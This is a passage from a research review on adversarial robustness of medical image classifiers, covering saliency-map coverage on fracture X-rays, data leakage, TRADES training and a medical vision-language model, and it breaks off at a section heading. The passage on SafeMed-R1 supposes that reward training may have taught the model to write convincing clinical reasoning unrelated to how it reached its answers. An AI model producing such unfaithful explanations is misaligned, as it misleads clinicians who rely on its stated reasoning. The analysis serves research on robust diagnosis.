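| Clean accuracy | 93.48% | All five above 93.48% |
| Robust accuracy | 0% | 86.96% |
| Coverage by Integrated Gradients | 3.64% | 29.11% |
| Coverage by gradient maps | 10.39% | 31.65% |

On whole images, the standard model classified 473 of the 506 X-rays correctly before the attack and none after it. The most robust model classified 440 correctly under attack. Robustness learned on photographs evidently carries over to X-rays, at least against this attack.

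### Counting the fractures a map covers

Coverage is the share of expert-marked fracture points that fall within the highest-scoring part of a saliency map. For $P$ marked points $p_1,\dots,p_P$ and a map $M$, it is

$$C_q=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\mathbf{1}\big[M(p_j)\ge t_q\big]$$

where $t_q$ is the cut-off that only the top $q$ percent of pixels in that image reach, and the bracket counts 1 if the point reaches it and 0 if not. The figures in the table use the top 5%. On a 224 by 224 image that is 2,509 pixels, about as many as in a square of 50 by 50.

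A map that scored pixels at random would cover 5% of the marked points. The best maps from robust models cover about 30%. The standard model's gradient maps cover 10%, and its Integrated Gradients maps cover slightly less than 5%. Even the best maps are modest in clinical terms, because they miss about seven in ten marked points.

The surgeons marked only 69 images. The robust models' two best coverage figures exactly match 23 and 25 hits out of 79 points, so there were probably about 79 points. If so, a coverage of 29% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Chance would produce about 4 hits, so 23 is far too many to be luck. The standard model's 10.39% corresponds to about 8 hits, and random maps would do that well about one time in 25.

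Chance is a lenient comparison, however, because fractures occur in bone, which fills only part of the image. If bone took up a quarter of the average X-ray, a map that scattered its top 5% at random over bone would cover 20% of the points, or about 16 of 79. That is only 7 to 9 fewer hits than the best robust results. So a good part of the robust models' advantage could come from highlighting bone rather than background. The standard model's maps may not do even that, which would fit the scattered speckle that other groups saw on standard gradient maps.

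The choice of saliency method matters much more for the standard model than for the best robust ones. The baseline for Integrated Gradients may be part of the reason. Captum, the software the team used, defaults to an image of zeros. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that image is black, which would reduce the attribution given to dark fracture lines. But this would affect the robust models too, and their best coverage hardly changes between methods, so the baseline can't be the whole explanation.

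### Does more robustness mean better alignment?

Najafi and colleagues conclude that robust models' explanations agree better with clinically meaningful regions. Their data support this when the one standard model is compared with the best robust ones. Supporting the stronger claim that clinical alignment rises with robustness requires a trend among the robust models.

Spearman's rank correlation measures such a trend. Rank the models once by robust accuracy and once by coverage, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of model $i$. Then

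$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which for five models is $1-\sum d_i^2/20$. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Five models can come in 120 different orders, so it is easy to count how often a random order would do at least as well as the observed one.

| Saliency method | Rank correlation, five robust models | Share of random orders that do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
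| Integrated Gradients | 0.7 | 14 of 120 (12%) |
| Gradient map | 0.4 | 31 of 120 (26%) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.3 | 41 of 120 (34%) |

All three correlations are positive, but none is distinguishable from chance. With five models, a correlation must reach 0.9 to pass the usual 5% threshold in a test that counts only positive trends, and a perfect 1 in a test that counts trends in either direction. The three correlations are also not independent of each other, because they use the same five models and the same marked points.

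Adding the standard model makes the trend look stronger. If it ranked last in both robust accuracy and coverage, that one model would raise the correlation for Integrated Gradients from 0.7 to 0.83, even though the order of the robust models stayed the same.

The coverage figures are also subject to sampling error. With about 79 points, two robust models with coverage near 25% would have to differ by about 14 percentage points before the difference could be distinguished from chance. The team checked the models on the same points, which could reduce this threshold somewhat. The order of the robust models may therefore partly reflect which 69 images the surgeons happened to mark, and the data are compatible with either a strong trend or no trend.

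### The missing cost in accuracy

The standard model was also the least accurate of the six on unaltered X-rays, so this experiment shows no loss of clean accuracy from robustness. With 506 test images, though, a difference of less than about 3 percentage points between two models could easily be chance.

Freezing the layers also limited the standard model's accuracy. In *Pre-trained Under Noise*, Hoover, Elsayed and colleagues (2025) used the same X-ray collection with its published split into training and test images. They retrained more layers of two standard networks, and ResNet50 reached a clean accuracy of 95.06% and EfficientNetV2-S reached 98.62%. EfficientNetV2-S made 7 errors on the 506 test images, compared with 33 for the standard model of Najafi and colleagues. A hospital with no interest in robustness would retrain as many layers as helped, so the fair comparison, which Najafi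 and colleagues didn't make, is between the best robust model and the best standard model.

### Other differences between the six networks

The six networks differ in robustness, but also in architecture and pretraining, either of which can change the results. In Rodriguez and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, an adversarially trained ResNet with 8 layers had 82.1% accuracy under PGD, while one with 50 layers had 61.1%. A network's rank by robust accuracy therefore depends partly on its architecture.

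Standard networks can differ just as much in how they cope with random noise. When Hoover and colleagues added Gaussian noise at a level of 0.001 to the test X-rays, VGG16, an older network of 16 layers, kept an accuracy of 83.79%. ResNet50 and EfficientNetV2-S both fell to exactly 47.04%, or 238 of 506 images, which probably means that each gave every X-ray the same answer. (If the noise level is a variance on the scale from 0 to 1, as is common in image software, it typically moves a pixel by about 8 grey levels.)

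Hoover and colleagues attribute the difference to complexity and recommend VGG16 for clinics with poor equipment. But a small network of their own, with four convolutional blocks, declined more gradually than the two large networks and was still down to 50% at the same noise level, so simplicity alone didn't protect it. They also retrained the networks differently. VGG16 kept all the filters it had learned from photographs and got only a new classification stage, whereas they retrained some of the filters in the two large networks. Either the extra retraining or the architecture could have caused the collapse. Najafi and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining the same part of every network.

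The attack, PGD with ten steps, is another weakness. It is enough to show that the standard model has no robustness, but for the robust models it gives only an upper limit on robustness. The stronger AutoAttack might rank those models differently, which would change all three rank correlations.

The article also describes its experts inconsistently, so it is unclear who marked the fractures or how far two experts would have agreed. Without a measure of agreement, nobody knows what coverage a perfect map would have. If two surgeons often placed their points some distance apart on the same fracture, a map could follow the fracture correctly and still miss the recorded point.

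### Copies of the same X-ray

Krishnan and Sundaresan (2026), in *Impact of quantization on various CNN architectures for bone fracture detection*, examined what appears to be the same collection, in which they counted 10,581 images. They used file hashes to find and remove duplicate images. This left 3,883 images, so nearly two thirds of the collection consisted of extra copies. They report that the copies caused data leakage, meaning that images used for testing also appeared in the training data.

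If a random split puts 87% of the files in the training set, a test X-ray with one duplicate in the collection has an 87% chance of having that duplicate in the training set. With two duplicates, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 98%. Nobody has published how many of the 506 test images have a duplicate in the training set, and there could be fewer than these percentages suggest if the copies were made after the split.

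Hoover and colleagues note that the collection already contains rotated versions of its images. A rotated X-ray has a different hash, so removing identical files doesn't remove it, and some of the 3,883 remaining images may still show the same wrist at another angle.

Leakage lets a classifier score well by memorizing images. Training only the last layer limits this but doesn't prevent it. A ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 inputs and can usually fit even random labels for up to about 4,000 distinct images, and the training set probably had fewer. Networks with more retrained layers can memorize more, so the 98.62% that Hoover and colleagues report may be more inflated than the figures of Najafi and colleagues. This makes the comparison of clean accuracy above less reliable.

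The effect of leakage on robust accuracy is harder to predict. A network that has memorized an X-ray may place it far from the boundary between the classes, so an attack has to move it further. That could raise robust accuracy for the robust models while leaving the standard model at 0. Leakage seems unlikely to explain the whole gap of 87 percentage points, since all six networks were trained on the same images.

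### An audit of saliency maps on arms and hands

In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations of Automated AI Musculoskeletal Diagnoses*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) measured how good six saliency-map methods are on bone X-rays, without considering robustness. They used MURA, a collection of 40,561 upper-limb X-rays from 14,863 examinations, which radiologists labelled as normal or abnormal (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017, *MURA*). The abnormal label covers arthritis and metal implants as well as fractures.

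The audit used networks of two standard architectures, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. The team held back 1,276 images for testing, and three radiologists drew boxes around the abnormalities in the 638 abnormal ones. The six methods were the gradient map, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, smooth Integrated Gradients and XRAI. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, and smooth Integrated Gradients does the same for Integrated Gradients. XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients over whole regions instead of single pixels.

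The team applied four criteria from *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021). A trustworthy map should mark the abnormality (localisation). It should look much the same for a second network trained with the same architecture (repeatability) and for a network with a different architecture trained for the same task (reproducibility). But it should change when random numbers replace the network's weights, because a map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned.

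| Criterion | Worst method | Best method | Average radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation (area under the precision–recall curve) | 0.438 (SmoothGrad) | 0.590 (XRAI) | 0.816 |
| Repeatability (overlap, IoU) | 0.427 (SmoothGrad) | 0.551 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.613 |
| Reproducibility (overlap, IoU) | 0.250 (SmoothGrad) | 0.502 (XRAI) | 0.613 |

Precision here is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the radiologists' boxes, and recall is the share of the boxes' area that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises both across all cut-offs and equals 1 for a perfect map. IoU is the overlap measure that Khakzar and colleagues used.

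All methods except smooth Integrated Gradients passed the test with random weights. None matched the radiologists on the other criteria, so no method met all four.

The average radiologist scored 0.816 out of a possible 1 on localisation, so experts disagree noticeably about where an abnormality begins and ends. Najafi and colleagues have no comparable radiologist score for judging their coverage figures of 29% and 32%.

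The reproducibility figures raise a more serious problem for the comparison of six networks. Two regions of equal size share only 40% of their area at an IoU of 0.25, and about two thirds at 0.50. Switching between standard architectures can therefore move much of the highlighted area, even with no difference in robust training. Two of the RobustBench networks could easily differ in coverage for the same reason. Repeatability wasn't much better, so even the single standard model might have scored differently after another training run.

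*Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms for Musculoskeletal Radiograph Abnormality Detection?* (2022), an earlier conference abstract on the same audit, is more favourable to the maps. It describes their localisation as reasonable, with AUCs from 0.755 to 0.863. But when an abnormality is small, the AUC can be high even if most of the highlighted area is wrong. For example, if a fracture fills 5% of an image and a map highlights the whole fracture plus another 15% of the image, three quarters of the highlighted pixels are in the wrong place. The AUC is still 0.92, because the wrongly highlighted pixels make up only 16% of the background. The later figures are the better guide because they come from precision–recall curves, which take into account the share of highlighted pixels that are wrong.

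The two versions also report different results for individual methods. In the abstract, smooth Integrated Gradients passed the test with random weights and Grad-CAM failed it, while the article reports the reverse. Whether a particular method passes evidently depends on details of the test, but in both versions no method passed every test.

More recent fracture studies still differ on what a plausible map proves. *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning for Body-Part-Aware Fracture Detection in Musculoskeletal X-Rays* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM, a variant of it and occlusion maps all highlighted the same anatomically sensible regions. It takes this as confirmation that the network learned real signs of fracture rather than shortcuts. Agreement between gradient and occlusion methods is some evidence that the maps are faithful to the network, because occlusion tests how covering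 parts of the image changes the prediction. But it can't rule out shortcuts. All the methods would also agree on a metal marker if the network used one, and a map that highlighted a plaster cast could look anatomically sensible because the cast covers the fracture. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* (2026) had no expert-marked regions to compare its maps with, so it concludes only that they show areas associated with the predictions, which might be normal anatomy or image artefacts.

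### A controlled comparison

To test whether robustness itself improves the maps, a team would have to vary robustness and hold everything else constant. It could train one architecture, with the same pretraining, at several perturbation budgets, such as ε = 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Four runs at each budget, with different random seeds, would give 20 networks, enough to distinguish a rank correlation of about 0.45 from chance in a two-sided test. The repeated runs would also show how much coverage varies among networks trained at the same budget.

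The same design could separate two questions that Najafi and colleagues could not separate. One set of networks would get robust training on photographs and then a new last layer, and the other would get adversarial training on the X-rays. If only the second set had better maps, downloading a robust network would not be enough to improve the maps.

Splitting the data needs equal care. *Reliability- and Anatomy-Consistency-Aware Multimodal Learning for Robust Fracture Classification from Bangladeshi Radiographs* (2026) used file hashes to keep identical images in the same split, which is a minimum. Handling rotated copies and repeat X-rays of the same person would require keeping all of a patient's images together, and the dataset would need patient identifiers to do this.

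FracAtlas, a larger set of marked fractures, contains 4,083 X-rays from three hospitals in Bangladesh. According to Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image collections, 717 of them show a total of 922 fractures, all outlined. Two radiologists and an orthopaedist marked the fractures (Morton, 2023, *Researchers launch free AI x-ray dataset for bone fracture diagnosis*). With 922 fractures instead of about 79 points, the smallest detectable difference between two models with coverage near 25% would fall from about 14 percentage points to about 4. The outlines would also let the team measure how much of each fracture a map covers, so a near miss would no longer count as a complete miss.

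The team would need a better baseline than a random map. They could swap maps between patients with X-rays of the same body part. If a map from another patient's wrist covers the fracture nearly as often, the maps mainly show where wrists usually break. They could also smooth the standard model's maps before taking the top 5%, to check whether the robust models do better only because their highlights are less scattered.

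### Blur, noise and compression on scaphoid X-rays

Published attacks on fracture classifiers seem to be rare, and other tests of their robustness mostly use the kinds of image damage that occur in ordinary work. The most detailed recent example is a study of the scaphoid, a small bone at the base of the thumb whose fractures are easy to miss. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture Radiographs*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) retrained an existing scaphoid classifier on 5,286 X-rays from a Taiwanese hospital group and tested it on 640 others, 46% of them with a fracture. One network finds the scaphoid and crops the image around it, and a second, an EfficientNetB1, classifies the crop at 240 by 240 pixels.

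Lin and colleagues then made 43 altered versions of the test set, and the table shows some of them. The second column gives the root-mean-square change per pixel in grey levels, calculated from the average signal-to-noise ratios the team reports. Precision is now the share of "fractured" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of fractures that the classifier finds.

| Alteration | Typical change | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
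|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |
| Grey noise, standard deviation 4 | 4.0 | 84.2% | 79.9% | 87.8% |
| Grey noise, standard deviation 6 | 6.0 | 77.3% | 70.3% | 88.1% |
| Slight blur (σ = 1 pixel) | 1.9 | 84.2% | 78.4% | 90.9% |
| Strong blur (σ = 3 pixels) | 4.6 | 72.0% | 65.3% | 84.1% |
| Strongest JPEG compression | 6.0 | 76.6% | 68.5% | 91.2% |
| Weakest contrast enhancement | 10.7 | 88.8% | 91.8% | 83.1% |
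| Strongest contrast enhancement | 42 | 77.0% | 93.5% | 53.9% |
| Whole X-ray shrunk to 400 pixels wide | 10.8 | 71.9% | 63.5% | 91.5% |
| Worst screenshot | – | 78.1% | 71.2% | 88.1% |

Random noise with a standard deviation of 4 grey levels lowers the classifier's accuracy by about 8 percentage points. PGD, changing each pixel by at most 4 levels, lowered the accuracy of Najafi and colleagues' standard model from 93.48% to 0. The comparison is rough because the networks and bones differ, but the weighted-sum example predicts this kind of gap.

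Even without an attack, the harm from altering an image doesn't depend only on how much the pixels change. Slight blur changes the pixels half as much as grey noise of standard deviation 4 but does the same harm, presumably because blur acts on edges, where the evidence of a fracture lies, while most of the noise cancels out or falls on pixels that matter little. For the same amount of pixel change, real image degradation thus does more harm than random noise but less than the worst case.

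Cancellation may also explain why noise that differed between the network's three colour channels did less harm than grey noise of the same strength, which puzzled Lin and colleagues. The network's first layer may add the channels together, so that independent noise partly averages out and acts like grey noise about 1.7 times weaker. This is simpler than their suggestion that the difference arose because the training images were all grey. It fits the results at low strengths, where colour noise with a standard deviation of 4 gave an accuracy of 88.9% and grey noise with a standard deviation of 2 gave 89.1%. At higher strengths, colour noise did more harm than cancellation predicts.

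Different alterations cause different kinds of error, and the kind of error matters to patients. Of the 295 fractures in the test set, the classifier missed 26 on unaltered images and 136 after the strongest contrast enhancement. Some viewing software applies this method, contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation, to bring out local detail for radiologists, which could make the classifier miss nearly half of the fractures. Lin and colleagues recommend the method only for classifiers whose training included it.

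Strong blur had the opposite effect. False alarms rose from 25 to 132 among the 345 healthy bones, while the classifier still found 248 of the fractures. Lin and colleagues suppose that blur harms detection by removing edges and affecting the fracture features, but that alone would probably cause mostly missed fractures. The classifier may instead treat the loss of fine bone texture as a sign of a fracture. Or blur may raise all scores, much as a change of hospital lowered them in the study by Chapagai and colleagues, so that more healthy bones pass the fixed cut-off of 0.5. Saliency maps of the blurred healthy bones might help to decide between these explanations, but the study has none.

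Shrinking the X-ray produced even more false alarms, 155 of 345. The whole wrist was then only 400 pixels wide, which left very few pixels for the scaphoid. Screenshots caused similar losses, and the team advises zooming in on the bone before taking one. JPEG compression was fairly harmless at low settings. The article's text reports accuracy above 81% even at the strongest setting, but its table gives 76.6%.

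Scaphoid fractures would be a harder test for robust models than the X-rays that Najafi and colleagues used. Those X-rays came from all over the body, and many probably show large, obvious breaks, for which robust features learned from photographs were good enough. A scaphoid fracture often appears as a faint line, which robust training makes a network less likely to use.

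## Does a robust model diagnose less accurately?

A small perturbation to an image can erase a real sign of injury, such as a faint scaphoid fracture. A network that stops using such signs should lose some accuracy, and the loss depends on how much diagnostic information they carry. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) measured both the information and the loss on five kinds of medical image.

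### Learning from wrong labels

The team ran the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on MedMNIST, a collection of datasets of small medical images. They used 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255 to push each correctly classified training image towards a random class, labelled it with that class, and trained a new network on the relabelled images. They tested this network on the original test images with their correct labels.

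The new training set looks to a pathologist like ordinary slides with random labels. A network that learned only visible structure from it would do no better than guessing. On PathMNIST, which has nine classes of bowel tissue, the new network reached a balanced accuracy of 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50%. It also scored well above chance on the other three datasets.

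Mouton and colleagues conclude that nonrobust features alone must be responsible. That is slightly too strong, because a perturbation can also add a trace of visible structure from the chosen class. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examined the original experiment on photographs and found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Leakage on that scale would not account for 59% on bowel tissue, but nonrobust features probably contribute somewhat less than that figure suggests. The pneumonia result is more secure if the random class always differed from the true one. With two classes, every X-ray with pneumonia would then be labeled "normal" and vice versa, so a network that learned from the visible signs would score below 50%.

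### The TRADES loss

To find out what a network loses without these features, Mouton and colleagues trained robust models with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived from a simple identity. An attack leaves a classifier with a wrong answer in one of two cases. Either the classifier was already wrong on the unaltered image, or the image lies so close to the boundary between classes that a perturbation within ε can push it across:

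$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}$$

Reducing one of the two terms can increase the other. In an extreme example from the same work, the data are points on a line, and the correct class alternates between neighbouring intervals of width ε. A classifier that matches these intervals makes no mistakes on unaltered points, but an attacker can move every point into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error in this example.

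TRADES has one term for each kind of error. If $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image $x$, and $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=-\ln p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is 0 when the two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The weight β sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy. The second term doesn't involve the label, so a hospital could also compute it on unlabelled X-rays.

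The borderline wrist from earlier shows how training with this loss can reduce accuracy. The network gives the fractured wrist a 60% probability of fracture, and the attack lowers it to 40%. The first term is 0.51 and the divergence is 0.08, so with β = 5 the loss is about 0.9. If the network instead gave 50% with or without the attack, the first term would rise to 0.69 and the divergence would be zero, making the loss 0.69. So at β = 5 training favors 50% over the correct but fragile 60%. At β = 1 the 60% prediction has the lower loss, about 0.6.

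Zhang, Xing and colleagues varied the weight in experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it further to 5 was a much worse trade-off, adding another 6 points of robust accuracy but lowering clean accuracy by another 5. On handwritten digits, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The researchers suggest that the drop was smaller because the task is easier.

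Medical images show a similar pattern. In the study by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the kidney-cancer network's AUC by only 0.006, from 0.960. On a second task, where the standard model's AUC was only 0.782, adversarial training lowered it by 0.028.

### The price and what it bought

Mouton and colleagues set β = 5 and ε = 4/255. They also tested every network on copies of the test images corrupted by changes such as noise, blur, altered contrast and JPEG compression. The table gives balanced accuracy on bowel tissue (PathMNIST) and retinal OCT scans (OctMNIST), the two datasets with the largest published differences.

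| Test images | Bowel tissue, standard | Bowel tissue, robust | Retinal OCT, standard | Retinal OCT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.55% | 76.08% | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Corrupted, average | 24.89% | 45.78% | 27.72% | 60.90% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | 0% | 57.45% | 0% | 59.00% |

Across the five datasets, robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points and raised robust accuracy from about zero to between 57% and 74%. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the drop, because the team tried 12 to 32 combinations of settings for each robust model. But they never varied β, and they stopped training when accuracy on attacked images was best. Both choices favour robustness over clean accuracy. Judging by the photograph results, setting β to 1 might have recovered several points. Doubling ε to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy slightly further but left the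 overall pattern unchanged.

The corrupted images reverse the ranking. OctMNIST has four classes, so the standard model's 27.72% was hardly better than guessing, while the robust model still got three in five right. The size of the gap depends on how harsh the corruptions are. The standard networks that Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao tested on the same bowel-tissue dataset were right after 66% to 72% of random changes in focus and 77% of changes in colour saturation. A standard model that averaged 25% accuracy must have faced much harsher corruptions. Mouton and colleagues also trained without corrupted images, and they acknowledge that including them could shrink the gap.

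Pneumonia was the exception, because the robust model was not the best on corrupted X-rays and the network trained only on nonrobust features still performed well on them. On unaltered X-rays, that network scored 81.62%, only about 2 points below the robust model's 83.68%. So a feature that an attacker can reverse with a 4/255 perturbation may still survive ordinary damage to the image. Random changes to a pattern spread thinly over many pixels would mostly cancel, as in the weighted-sum example. Chest X-rays are the closest of these datasets to bone X-rays, so this exception is more relevant to fractures than the two large gains in the table.

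The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and all the networks shared the same convolutional architecture. Each pixel covers the same area as a 7 by 7 block of a 224 by 224 image, so a hairline fracture would disappear at this resolution. The experiment therefore can't show how much diagnosis depends on fine detail, where one would expect robust training to do the most harm.

### Larger images

In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) used larger images: chest X-rays of 225 by 225 pixels, mammograms of 1,024 by 1,024 and lung ultrasound frames of 255 by 255. Adversarial training left clean accuracy intact on X-rays and mammograms but lowered it on ultrasound.

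The mammogram result is weak evidence that robustness doesn't reduce accuracy. If ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, as the notation suggests, the training attack could change each mammogram pixel by only about 0.04 grey levels when spread evenly. At most attack strengths, the resulting network was no more than about 5 percentage points more robust than the standard one, so it gained little robustness that could have reduced its accuracy. The same calculation gives about 2.3 grey levels for X-rays, which is a stronger attack, so the lack of an accuracy loss there is more informative.

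The ultrasound model lost accuracy when adversarially trained with perturbations of only 0.3 grey levels. Overlap between the training and test sets may explain some of this loss. The 3,119 frames came from 195 videos, and if the random split put frames from the same video in both sets, a standard network could identify the video by its fine speckle and output the diagnosis it had learned for that video. Adversarial training would make that harder. Some of the measured loss would then not apply to new patients, because the standard model would not have seen their videos in training.

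The same experiments also narrow the claim that robust models cope better with changed images. Networks given only adversarial training remained sensitive to a shift in contrast on all three kinds of image. This makes sense because a contrast change alters large areas of the image together by far more than ε, and the training attack never produces anything like it. Networks trained on contrast changes handled them best. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues then combined the two approaches by training on the attacked image and adding a penalty when the network's outputs for the clean, contrast-altered and attacked versions differ. This method came first or second in most comparisons, though it slightly reduced clean accuracy on ultrasound. A hospital concerned mainly about scanner settings would probably benefit more from adding altered images to the training set than from adversarial training.

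### Why did the chest X-ray study find no cost?

Han and colleagues reported no significant loss of accuracy with a large X-ray collection and dual batch normalisation. More data cannot be the whole reason, because PathMNIST has 89,996 training images and robust training still lowered accuracy by 12 points there. Part of the reason is that Han and colleagues used a smaller perturbation budget. Their ε of 0.005 is 1.3 grey levels, a third of what Mouton and colleagues allowed, so training discouraged fewer features.

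Dual normalisation probably explains most of the rest. If the reported AUCs came from the clean branch, as seems likely, that branch could keep using nonrobust features, so it would have gained little robustness and lost little accuracy. Han and colleagues explain its accuracy in much the same way. On this reading the two studies agree, because accuracy falls only when a network gives up nonrobust features.

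The results from a second hospital are harder to reconcile with the idea that robust features hold up better when images change. There, the dual model was slightly worse than the standard one on three findings, and the model with single normalisation, whose robustness is least in doubt, was worse than the dual model. One difference is that Han and colleagues randomly altered contrast and brightness while training all their models, which prepared their standard model for some of the differences between scanners. The standard models of Mouton and colleagues had no such preparation. Hospitals also differ in their patients and in how they label findings, which blur and noise don't imitate.

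For a hospital deciding what to install, the external test deserves more weight than the artificial corruptions. It involves only one pair of institutions, but the shift between them was real. Its results don't support the idea that robust training alone helps a classifier work well at a different hospital.

### Should a classifier use signs that nobody can see?

These results show a conflict between accuracy and readability, because some patterns that predict the diagnosis are invisible to clinicians. Removing them can make a saliency map easier to read, but it can also make the network miss disease. Mouton and colleagues didn't count missed diagnoses separately, and balanced accuracy also falls when the classifier raises false alarms or confuses two kinds of tissue. The number of patients harmed could therefore be much smaller or larger than the lost percentage points suggest. Han and colleagues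 measured sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the classifier finds, and reported no significant difference between the standard and dual models. But their dual model probably still used nonrobust features, so this result doesn't show what removing them would do.

The argument for keeping such patterns is that patients benefit from a correct answer even if no one can see the reason for it. This argument is stronger when a radiologist reads the same image, because a classifier restricted to signs people can see may miss the same cases the radiologist does. Suppose a radiologist finds 90 of 100 fractures. A classifier that relies on the same visible signs might find the same 90 and add nothing. A classifier that finds a different 90, including five the radiologist missed, could raise the total to 95.

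However, people can't check a pattern they can't see. It might come from early disease, or from the scanner used for the sickest patients. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes networks that relied on characteristics of the hospital and the patient instead of disease, and did much worse at other hospitals. Its adversarial approach trains the classifier to give answers that don't depend on whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from the front or the back, and doesn't involve perturbing pixels. This training improved results at outside hospitals. But the beam's direction has large, visible effects on an X-ray, so training against tiny perturbations would not necessarily have stopped the network from relying on it.

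In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues built training sets of photographs containing mainly robust or mainly nonrobust features. They trained models on each set with several learning methods and divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy from the original photographs. With ordinary labelled training on a set of 200 classes, nonrobust features preserved 65% of the original accuracy and robust features 88%. With contrastive learning, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, nonrobust features preserved 7% and robust features 78%. They conclude that nonrobust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This doesn't settle the medical question, because nothing in training without diagnoses favours retaining a faint pattern that matters only for the diagnosis, even if the disease causes the pattern.

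Keeping nonrobust features also makes a classifier easier to attack. Ilyas and colleagues found that perturbations computed on another network most often fooled the architectures that learned best from relabelled photographs. Different networks apparently learn similar nonrobust features, so an attacker can exploit them using a substitute network.

Mouton and colleagues advise against nonrobust features where the images may change and safety and interpretation matter most, but would keep them where accuracy on familiar images is the only goal. They add that nobody has established which kind of model clinicians would prefer. Their rule is sensible, but it treats all nonrobust features alike. It would be more useful to distinguish those that still predict the disease at another hospital from those that don't. A team could separate the two by running the relabelling experiment on one hospital's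 images and testing the new network on another's. Without such evidence, a hospital that can't test a classifier on its own patients has more reason to avoid nonrobust features than one that can.

### Models that answer questions in words

Many newer medical systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested whether robust training also makes these models less accurate. They used 88,995 pairs of images and multiple-choice questions covering eight types of imaging, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model with about four billion weights.

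They built two versions. Instruct learned from example answers and replies directly, while Think writes out its reasoning first. Think had a second stage of training in which it produced several replies to each question, and a separate model scored the reasoning in each. Training then made replies with above-average scores more likely. For the robust variants, the team added PGD perturbations to the model's internal numerical representation of the input at every training stage.

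| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B without medical training | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Standard, direct answer | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Standard, written reasoning | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Robust, direct answer | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| Robust, written reasoning | 91.47% | 84.45% |

Robust training lowered clean accuracy by a little under 3 percentage points and raised accuracy under attack by more than 55, a much better trade-off than on the small MedMNIST images. The change in clean accuracy varied by image type. The model that answers directly lost about 7 points on CT and 5 on OCT, but gained slightly on X-rays and retinal photographs.

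Ordinary medical training raised clean accuracy by 17 points and cut accuracy under attack by more than half. One would expect this if much of the new skill rested on nonrobust features. The untrained model's scores for each type of image are all whole percentages, which suggests a smaller test sample, but sampling error wouldn't explain a difference of 33 points.

Written reasoning slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Under attack, accuracy with written reasoning was about 2 points higher in the robust models and about 1 point lower in the standard ones. Pramana and colleagues infer that reasoning step by step helps a model compensate for misleading visual cues, and that interpretability and security reinforce each other. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the robust Think model also had a second round of adversarial training that the Instruct model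 never received. This could account for the whole gain. That round rewarded coherent and clinically sound reasoning whether or not the final answer was right, so the model may have learned to write convincing explanations without basing its answers on them.

The attack results are also upper limits. Pramana and colleagues tested the models only with PGD on the image, and they note that they did not test attacks on the wording or on the reasoning itself. Attacks on the reasoning might do more damage to the Think model in particular, because its answer depends on the text it has just written.

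Better training methods may also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that adversarial training helps a general vision-language model when it changes some layers, but that changes to the deep layers tend to harm both clean accuracy and robustness to new data. A method based on this finding beat an established one by 10.8% in clean accuracy and 4.4% in robustness, averaged over 16 image collections, with 640 times fewer training images. If medical models behave the same way, they lose some accuracy because robust training changes too much of the network, and a hospital could recover that accuracy without bringing back features that an attacker can reverse.

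## How far can a saliency map be trusted, and does robust training help?

A hospital might accept some loss of accuracy if robust training gave clinicians saliency maps they could rely on. But a map can be easy to read and still be unreliable, because either the map or the classifier's answer can change without the other.

### Why a map can move when the score doesn't

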